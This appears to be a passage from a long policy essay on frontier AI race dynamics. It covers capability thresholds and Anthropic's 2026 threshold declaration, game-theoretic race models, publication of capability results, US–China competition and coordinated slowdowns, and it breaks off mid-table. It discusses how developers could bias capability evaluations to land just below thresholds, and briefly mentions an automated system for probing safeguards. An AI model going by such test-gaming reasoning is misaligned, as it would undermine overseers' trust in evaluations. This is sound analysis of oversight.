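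Some of Anthropic's reasons for these changes are persuasive. It said that fixed testing methods went out of date and that nobody knew enough to set a precise margin. One percent of compute might also be too little for a model that determined attackers would work on for months. But a margin protects against weak testing even if its exact size is arbitrary. In the worked example, testers who draw out only 90 percent of a model's ability will score any model with a true capability below about 11.1 as under 10. A developer can get such a score without faking anything if it stops trying to improve the result.

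Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, the threshold would not be crossed if the rate of progress would have halved without AI and AI restored it to the old rate. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each gain leads to a larger one. That distinction is sensible, but the timing deserves a closer look because the revision took effect on July 8 and the next Risk Report assessed the models as they stood a week later, on July 15.

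That report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In the policy's illustration, a factor of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. We would expect a developer that understates its measurements to report a figure just below the threshold, but an honestly measured figure would also pass through 1.97 as it rose to 2.

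Mowshowitz expects frontier developers to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold, even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, thresholds guide companies' judgment more than they bind it. He would still like companies to honor a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will tend to find reasons why it doesn't.

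### The threshold that Anthropic said it had met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had determined that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Zinner compared the filing with its earlier versions. In October, Anthropic had warned that it might recognize a major acceleration only afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that the company seemed to have already crossed it. The safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the declaration, said this model had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Both statements can be true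 because one was about a single model and the other was about the company's expected pace.

The declaration is evidence against the most cynical view of thresholds. Anthropic controlled the definition and the measurement and could have waited for clearer data, but it used a forecast to classify itself as above the threshold.

The example is less reassuring because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal penalties. Zinner also found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Anthropic may therefore have been more candid in the filing than it would be in a document with no legal force.

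Crossing the threshold had also come to carry lighter consequences in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Meeting the automated-research threshold now calls for measures such as ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development that AI systems check for problems, and risk reports with outside review. One measure, an automated system for finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards, was ready before the declaration. The company completed it on October 6, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

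In the worked example, if the cost of the duty falls from 4 to 1, only firms with *a* between 10 and 11 still stop at the threshold. A firm with *a* = 11.5 would have stopped when the cost was 4, but now it crosses. So Anthropic's willingness to cross a threshold with modest consequences is weak evidence of what a developer would do if crossing meant a halt.

After the declaration, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. It still listed the July version of the policy as current on December 2, so the threshold had not changed. On November 30, it did announce some restraint in development along with its pause in releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and planned to wait 14 days after training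 each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said its main purposes were to secure the model's weights and improve alignment. Lotz doesn't connect the delay or the waiting period to the threshold, so we can't conclude that the threshold caused either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Holding back a release doesn't always lower a company's share price, at least when the company has only just gone public and its price is already volatile.

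### A common place to stop

Lawmakers may want developers to stay below a capability threshold. If a model with a capability above 10 is dangerous without safeguards, 20 firms that stop below 10 have done what the law was meant to achieve. Bunching below the 50-worker threshold in France is costly largely because a firm with 60 workers is more productive than one with 49 and poses little danger.

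This defence is weaker if danger rises smoothly with capability. With a threshold of 10, a model at 9.9 would be nearly as dangerous as one at 10.1, but its developer would avoid the safeguards. A regulator could respond by phasing in duties below the threshold, or by setting the threshold well below the capability it fears.

A published line could also help rivals stop together. Return to the example and take two firms with *a* = 11.5. Each now loses an extra 3 if the other passes 10 and it doesn't, perhaps because customers prefer the more capable model. A's earnings come first:

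| | B stops at 10 | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops at 10** | 130, 130 | 127, 128.25 |
| **A builds** | 128.25, 127 | 128.25, 128.25 |

Each firm does best by stopping if the other stops and by building if the other builds, so this is a stag hunt. The firms would have trouble choosing a stopping point by themselves, because each might prefer a different one. A threshold that both already know about gives them an obvious candidate.

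This arrangement is fragile, however. If being the only firm past the threshold brought in more than an extra 1.75, each firm would cross it regardless of what the other did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. A light duty can't hold back companies that expect to gain a lot from being first. For the arrangement to work, companies would also need to share a threshold and be able to see whether the other had crossed it. Companies' own frameworks differ, and Anthropic says it can't commit alone to the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry.

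### Evidence that would settle the question

Exact compute figures for models trained after the legal duties began would show whether developers cluster just below the thresholds. Regulators could collect these figures confidentially and publish only the distribution. They would also need to know how dangerous the models just below a threshold are without the safeguards, in order to distinguish harmful avoidance from the restraint the rule intended.

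To test whether a threshold makes developers hurry, researchers could compare how long developers test their models and how fast they improve them before and after the threshold is announced. Comparing these developers with others that have no such threshold would help separate its effect from the general acceleration of AI.

An independent evaluator could check for biased measurement by testing many models with the same fixed effort and comparing its scores with the developers'. A developer whose scores were always 5 percent lower might just be worse at testing, but scores that were lower only for models near a threshold would suggest that the threshold was influencing the tests. Developers that revise a threshold could also publish their next model's result under both the old definition and the new one.

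## Does publishing capability results speed up the race?

Published test results reach competitors as well as regulators and the public. Their effect on a race depends partly on what a developer publishes, because rivals learn different things from a score, a training method and a warning about danger.

### How publication could speed up a rival or slow it down

A published result can prove that something is possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search for some new capability costs $5 million and success is worth $30 million. A company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the capability is achievable and, if it is, a 60 percent chance that its search would succeed. The search is worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 30 = $3.6 million, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't try. If a rival then announces success, the search is worth 0.6 × 30 = $18 million, or $9 million if coming second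 halves the prize. Either figure exceeds the cost, so the company starts searching, even though the rival has revealed nothing about its method.

Even a rumor can speed up the race. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) notes that OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

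If the leading developer also publishes its method, it shortens its lead by saving work for its competitors. Impressive results may also attract investors and recruits to the whole field, though this effect is hard to separate from the appeal of the products themselves.

Finally, publication can show a competitor how close its rivals are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Sputnik. Before 1957, the United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite program but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower treated the speed of the American program as a low priority. The Soviet launch in October 1957 changed his mind, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

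Information can also correct a false fear of being behind. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviets had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the mistake encouraged a risky American buildup. But learning the truth didn't end the buildup, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles.

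Publication can also slow a race by alerting governments and by giving rivals shared evidence of danger, as Cotra argued. Once rivals have agreed on a slower pace, it could help them keep to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's internal progress becomes visible only after a lag, and a longer lag makes cheating more tempting. A company that secretly works at twice the agreed pace gains a month of lead for every month that nobody notices.

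### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues solved their race model under three conditions: no team knows anyone's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.5:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
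|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 2 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 5 | 0 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition because no team can discover that it is weak and needs to take risks. When a team reduces its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than a rival's victory. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the reduction also raises its risk of causing a disaster by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If this value is greater than 1, the team chooses full safety.

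Real developers know something about their own abilities, so the last two columns are the relevant comparison for publication. With these settings, a team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/1.5, up to a maximum of 1. If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity.

If two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7 and neither knows the other's capability, both feel strong enough to take full precautions, and there is no risk of disaster. If they learn each other's capabilities, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its safety to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80 percent. If the capabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.3, the stronger team chooses safety of 0.6 when it has no information about its rival, and the risk is 40 percent. Once it knows that it leads by 0.6, it can take full precautions.

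Public information therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. Its average effect depends on μ. With private information, a dangerous victory requires every team to be weak, and the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public information, it requires only that the top two teams be close, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/μ. In the table's setting, public information becomes riskier than private information when μ passes about 1.7. For two teams with an enmity of 1, public information is never safer.

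### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker team win sometimes. If A's score (capability minus safety) is higher than B's by *d*, then

Pr(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the race's decisiveness. A score advantage of 0.1 gives A a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. The Armstrong model is the limit in which *m* is infinite.

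When the model includes luck, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, private information becomes safer at about *m* = 6. Two teams that know they are evenly matched cut safety because a little extra speed can decide the race. As luck matters more, extra speed is worth less, and both teams quickly restore their precautions. Teams that don't know each other's capabilities adjust much more slowly.

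At a decisiveness of 6, which is high, a team that drops all its precautions beats an equally capable and fully careful rival more than 99 percent of the time. Today's AI market doesn't look like that, since several companies have stayed near the front for years. This gives some support to openness about capabilities. The case for openness would weaken if automated research turned a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

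The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a race can quickly become decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily in secret. Companies might likewise be open about AI research while progress is uncertain and become secretive when they can see how to win.

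### Why a rival might not believe a warning

A safety warning can also advertise a developer's progress. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive later called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing".

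Ding models a case in which lab A finds that its AI model is dangerous and decides whether to tell the public. A warning helps defenders, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so lab B would also take the warning as a sign that A is ahead. In Ding's numerical example, B gains 10 by speeding up if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. B loses 3 by speeding up in either case, and another 3 if the danger is real. With no news, B would expect a net loss of 1.4 from speeding up. If B learned of a randomly chosen dangerous finding, it would put the chance that A is advanced at 70 percent. Its expected gain from speeding up would then be 0.7 × 10 − 3 − 3 = 1, so it would speed up even though it believed the warning.

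But A chooses whether to issue a warning, and advanced labs stay silent more often because they lose more when a rival tries to catch up. Voluntary warnings are therefore weaker evidence of progress. In one version of the example, B speeds up after 61 percent of these warnings.

Ding also finds that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident overall, as long as the lab's only reward is avoiding an accident that would hurt it too. Such a lab wouldn't issue a warning if it expected the chase to add more danger than defenders removed, but a lab that also gains publicity or a subsidy might. When the reward in the example is large enough, every warning sets off a chase and the risk is higher than it would be with no warnings.

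In Ding's model, a lab can't fake the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines what happens when rivals suspect exaggeration. Two labs each have a private early-warning system, and each decides whether to do a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A lab that stops to do safety work may lose ground, so a lab that is shown evidence has reason to wonder whether its rival is trying to slow it down.

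Suppose a danger is real 20 percent of the time, and a lab always warns when it is real but also warns half the time when it isn't. After a warning, a rival should estimate the chance of real danger as 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 33 percent. If the rival could expose nine out of ten false warnings, that estimate would rise to 83 percent for a warning that passed its checks. The paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to verifying the evidence, and that showing only the most alarming evidence can undermine trust.

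Even a credible warning may not make labs act, because of what the paper calls a "hysteresis trap". (Hysteresis is a delay between a cause and its effect.) Each lab waits for the risk to get too high before acting, because it fears losing its place in the race. Suppose both labs would benefit from starting a safety project when the risk of disaster is 10 percent, but each waits until it reaches 40 percent. A fully convincing warning that the risk is 25 percent would not lead either lab to start the project.

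*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a small disaster would do little to slow a winner-take-all race unless it led to something that changed the payoffs, such as liability rules. The slowdowns after the Hugging Face attack suggest that small, temporary adjustments are more likely than the paper predicts.

### METR's report and the cryptography announcement

METR published the result of its November assessment of Anthropic, but not the best evidence for it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

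Anthropic's redactions were meant to keep useful information from competitors, but the published conclusions are useful to them too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR as seeing no bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from accelerating further. That would encourage a competitor deciding how much to invest in automating its own research. Mowshowitz adds that the report led many people to expect faster progress, which could alarm governments or attract investors.

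A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White acknowledged that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers have some protection because METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

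The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Other developers still learn from the announcement that such weaknesses exist and that AI can help find them, which makes a search more worthwhile. But they don't learn where to look, and without the dates they can't tell which company found the weaknesses first or how long it took. The companies also pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

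These two companies had less reason to suspect each other of manipulation, since each had found weaknesses on its own. That fits the prediction that warnings work best between rivals that can nearly verify them. But such rivals are also likely to be close in capability, which is when knowing each other's strength does the most harm in the Armstrong model.

Withholding the methods harmed defenders relatively little in this case, because they can switch to newer cryptography that doesn't share the weaknesses without knowing how an attack works. But the public can't judge the danger, because it hasn't been told which algorithms are affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from that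 agency alone described a "significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

### Has anyone measured the effect?

No study yet seems to separate the effect of publishing results from the effect of the models. Companies usually publish results when they release a model, so rivals may be reacting to lost customers or to their own tests of the model. Soon after Anthropic's April announcement, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. But the program had existed since February, and Ding concludes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement contained both a warning and benchmark results, so even if OpenAI had clearly reacted to it, we couldn't tell which of the two caused the reaction.

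A good study would need rivals' internal plans from before a disclosure, to see whether they then brought forward a training run or moved staff and computers to it. It would also need to separate faster capability research from defensive work. Researchers could compare announcements about models that outsiders could not use, such as Mythos Preview, with models released without a report, such as GPT-4.1. But companies choose what to announce, so a change in disclosure law that affected only some of them would give better evidence.

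### What each kind of disclosure costs

Developers have four broad options:

| Option | What competitors learn | What the public can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish results and methods | Almost everything | Very little |
| Publish results without methods | What is possible and roughly who is ahead | Whether the results are right |
| Publish after a delay | Everything, but later | Decisions the company makes in the meantime |
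| Tell only governments or auditors | Little, unless someone leaks or steals it | The results and the official response to them |

Publishing capability results can slow a race if the publication is complete enough. In Gan's model, labs that publish all their capability findings immediately slow to the pace they would choose jointly. No lab can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying, and because each lab's research moves all the others forward, each takes full account of the danger it adds. Having all of a rival's findings is very different from merely knowing that the rival is close. But Gan notes that real releases come late, that labs keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read the findings too. Publishing an attack on cryptography would also help criminals.

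Delaying publication works only against competitors that are further behind than the length of the delay. A six-month wait would have kept little from Google, which was about two months behind in October, but it would have denied most of the benefit to a Chinese developer seven months behind. During the delay, the public would have no evidence with which to question a release. If rivals had agreed to slow down, the delay would also give cheaters more time.

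Theory offers some support for adding confidential reporting to public warnings. When Ding adds a confidential channel to the example, some advanced labs use it, and the chance that a public warning sets off a chase falls from 61 to 8 percent. Accident risk falls more than six times as much as it did with public warnings alone, even though confidential reports reach fewer defenders. Those figures depend on the channel staying secret, and theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the exercises that *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes.

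The paper on those exercises favors mandatory transparency, even if only government officials see the information. But officials in different countries may not see the same information. Anthropic shared its cryptographic findings with the US government and refused to give the British committee METR's redacted evidence. If the public can't see that evidence, letting a second auditor examine it independently would at least show whether someone else would reach the same conclusions as METR.

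## How does a race between companies differ from a race between states?

A government can order the companies on its territory to report what they find, but nobody can give the United States or China such an order. A rule that restrains OpenAI may therefore have no effect on the Chinese government. The two races also differ in what the competitors can win, how soon they must act, who would suffer in a disaster and what each side can see.

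### Prizes, deadlines and damage

AI companies compete for customers and for investors' money, which buys the computing power for the next model. Karpf noted that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before its stock-market listing. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI postponed its own listing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

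Altman's explanation implies that public shareholders make it harder to slow down, but private companies have impatient investors too. His explanation is also a flattering reason for a delay. Anthropic's shares rose when it paused releases soon after listing, and the money from a listing can fund a slowdown as well as a faster race.

The stakes are higher in a race between states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, focus on a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world. Enmity can be much higher between states because a state that comes second to such a power could lose its independence, while a company that comes second usually keeps some customers.

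Companies usually have less time before a rival catches up, since the leading American developers are closer in capability to one another than to their Chinese competitors. A government doesn't have to report quarterly earnings, but it might panic if a rival seemed about to gain a permanent lead.

A company's shareholders can lose only what they invested, so most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A government would see its own citizens hurt. In the build-or-pause game, this difference makes *H* larger for states and a stag hunt more likely, although the larger prize for states makes one less likely.

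Companies can try each other's public models and hire each other's engineers, but they can't see what a rival is holding back. States can use satellites to watch a rival build data centers, and can track its energy use and chip supplies. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that a state could hardly hide a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. But a rival can't tell from seeing a building how good the model inside is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead.

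Courts and regulators can punish a company that breaks a rule, but no authority can do this to the great powers, which can only threaten each other with measures such as sanctions, sabotage or force.

### When a state that is behind will gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each want to be the first to deploy a risky technology successfully. There are three levels of knowledge, and in every period each state has a fixed chance of moving up one. A state can deploy now or wait until it knows more. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

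President Eisenhower faced a similar trade-off between performance and safety. He allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without waiting for his order, in case communications failed. He knew this made an accidental nuclear war more likely.

In the model, the winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e* (where *e* is enmity), and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

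In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state that is behind expects to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 percent chance of losing anyway. Suppose winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is the state's enmity toward its rival. Waiting is then worth −*e* and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6*e*, so the state deploys if *e* is above 0.25. If it were so far behind that deploying had only a 2 percent chance of winning, with the same chance of disaster, it would deploy only if *e* were above 0.83.

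The most dangerous laggard is therefore a hostile state close enough to have a chance of winning. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better, perhaps with a 1 percent risk of disaster instead of 10, so closing the gap makes the race safer. A laggard that is weak or less hostile waits, and the danger rises if it catches up and both states begin to deploy.

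The two-state model differs from the Armstrong model with public capabilities, where a smaller lead always means less safety. In the two-state model, a state with inferior technology sometimes wins, so a desperate gamble can succeed.

The leader may take more risk too. If it fears that its rival's gamble will cause a disaster for both, it has a reason to deploy early and end the race. That motive disappears if a disaster hurts only the state that causes it, but Stafford and colleagues find that their other main results still hold.

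Safety research can make disaster more likely in this model. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their riskiest versions as long as deploying one carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If researchers reduce that risk to just under 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. Larger safety gains reduce the danger. Lowering enmity never increases the danger, which is a reason to try diplomacy even when nobody knows how close the race is.

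### How fear of China limits rules at home

American AI companies compete with one another, but they also develop the AI that the United States would rely on in any race with China, so people can cite that race as a reason not to regulate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some rules, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with China. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Rendall and colleagues also suspect that some in the industry exaggerate the threat from China because they benefit from the policies it justifies, but this benefit doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

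In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. But he wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian states, chiefly China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the companies slowed by more than that lead.

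The lead works like a budget. Suppose it is 12 months, measured in progress at the old pace. One 12-month pause would use it up, as would three pauses of four months, and any further delay would hand over first place. If American developers work at half speed instead, they lose half a month of lead each month. Export controls can slow the rival, and theft can cut the lead at a stroke:

| Case | Lead at the start | Rival's speed | Time at half speed before the lead is gone | Total delay |
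|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 12 months | full | 24 months | 12 months |
| Export controls slow the rival by a quarter | 12 months | three-quarters | 48 months | 24 months |
| Theft of a model costs eight months | 4 months | full | 8 months | 4 months |
| Both | 4 months | three-quarters | 16 months | 8 months |

A twelve-month American lead is a generous assumption. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months, which would let American developers delay by only seven months before losing their lead. But a rival that learns from American models will slow down somewhat when American developers do. And if automated research had doubled American developers' speed but not China's, the Americans could work at half their new speed without losing any of their lead.

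Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says export controls have helped protect the democracies' lead in computing power. According to The Decoder, an analysis cited in the paper put the total computing capacity of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Despite this gap, Chinese developers remain close in capability, partly because they use smuggled chips and data centers abroad. Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its competitors.

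The United States' lead over China is useful for safety only if the leading American companies slow down together. If Anthropic or OpenAI alone had stopped for three months in October, Google would probably have overtaken it long before any Chinese developer did.

### Objections to slowing down

David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who objected that slowing down lets adversaries without the same safety concerns catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz reports that Sacks wrote that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

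A delay shorter than the United States' lead would bring China closer but not put it ahead, which answers part of the objection. Sacks has a stronger case if the lead is only four months, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, or if the United States needs a wide margin. Daring a company to slow down first is a poor test of its sincerity, because a company that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first. Anthropic later delayed training, which partly met the dare.

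Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for building a large lead and then "cashing in" part of it for safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that the US government would choose to use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce an American dictator.

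Others question whether first place is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would turn into military dominance. Factories, energy and alliances matter too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require being many steps ahead, not one. If so, a country could use up its lead and fall a month or two behind without disaster. But if AI that improves itself could quickly widen a small lead, even a short time in second place might be damaging.

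### Is a race between states self-defeating?

The case for racing treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to turn it into a stag hunt in three steps. These are one state's payoffs, of which they say only the order matters:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The case for racing** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Add the dangers of a race** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
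| **Doubt that winning brings dominance** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Add the benefits of cooperation** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if it doesn't, so any doubt about the rival favors racing. Only the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, make restraint the better choice against a restrained rival. With the numbers in the last row, a state should hold back if it is more than 33 percent sure that its rival will.

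Katzke and Futerman also describe a stag hunt, with payoffs that lower the required confidence to 11 percent. They infer that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. This inference depends on governments valuing mutual restraint as highly as Katzke and Futerman assume.

They also explain why a government might race even when racing endangers everyone. Suppose the United States could build superintelligence with a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, but believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If an agreement it could verify reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, the United States would do better to hold back.

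They argue mainly from the racers' premise that superintelligence would overpower every other military. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the rival could steal the model instead, the lead would vanish. Even a successful project would give the few people who controlled it overwhelming power over their own country. This is a good objection to a race for dominance, but a weaker one to competition in which nobody expects to dominate.

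Preventive war is the least certain part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would readily bomb another's data centers, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

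They also argue that China isn't clearly racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Neither side has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. Talk of a race could itself persuade China to start one. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers are not independent sources.

Even if the Chinese government has no such plan, Chinese companies could eliminate the American lead just by competing for customers. The government's intentions matter more for what would happen next and for whether an agreement is possible.

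### Which race each remedy reaches

Some remedies act on companies directly and affect the race between states only if other countries adopt them too:

| Remedy | Race it reaches | Payoff it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Company agreements | Companies that join | Reduces what a careful company loses to its rivals |
| Liability | Companies within reach of the courts | Makes a disaster more costly for the company that causes it |
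| Licensing | Companies that need the license to operate | Reduces the gain from skipping safety work |
| Compute caps | Companies under the cap; states if they adopt it jointly | Reduces the gain from outspending rivals on training |
| Export controls | States, through the rival's companies | Reduce the rival's chance of winning and the leader's cost of delay |
| Treaties | States, and companies through national law | Reduce the loss from holding back and, with penalties, the gain from cheating |

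## Can rival companies agree to slow down?

In most of the race models, each developer chooses its speed once. Real companies can change course every week and respond to what their rivals do. That could let them keep to a slower pace without government enforcement, because a company that speeds up today may lose more when its rivals respond than it gained by getting ahead. Fudenberg and Koh work out when the threat of that response is strong enough to sustain the slower pace.

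### A race that either firm can slow at any time

In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is its past speed added up over time. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than full speed. Both firms are safe while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.

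Firm A earns exp(*αA* − *βB*) at each moment, where *A* and *B* are the firms' capabilities. Its profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate *β*. "Racing" means increasing capability at full speed, and "pacing" means increasing it exactly as fast as the safety threshold rises.

The paper works through a case with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. If one unit of time is ten years, a firm at full speed raises its own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. The firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year.

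When two evenly matched firms both race, each firm's profit grows by 20 − 10 = 10 percent a year. When both pace themselves, they move at half speed and their profits grow by 5 percent a year. Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms earn more by racing if its danger is equivalent to a constant disaster risk of less than 5 percent a year.

If a firm is ahead of a rival that will race no matter what, dropping to half speed means giving up 10 points of growth, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. The leader gains by slowing for a while only if the danger is above 10 percent a year. In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

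| Danger of racing, per year | What two level firms can keep up |
|---|---|
| Below 5 percent | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 5 to 10 percent | Either one |
| Above 10 percent | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the top row, joint racing is the only possible outcome if the firms are also impatient enough. With these numbers, that would require the discount rate and the danger to add up to more than 50 percent a year.

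The middle row is a stag hunt, and the paper's worked case falls inside it, with a danger of 9 percent a year. The leader is at the safety threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If it slows to half speed, the rival catches up in two years. The value of each course to the leader, in years of its current profit, is:

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
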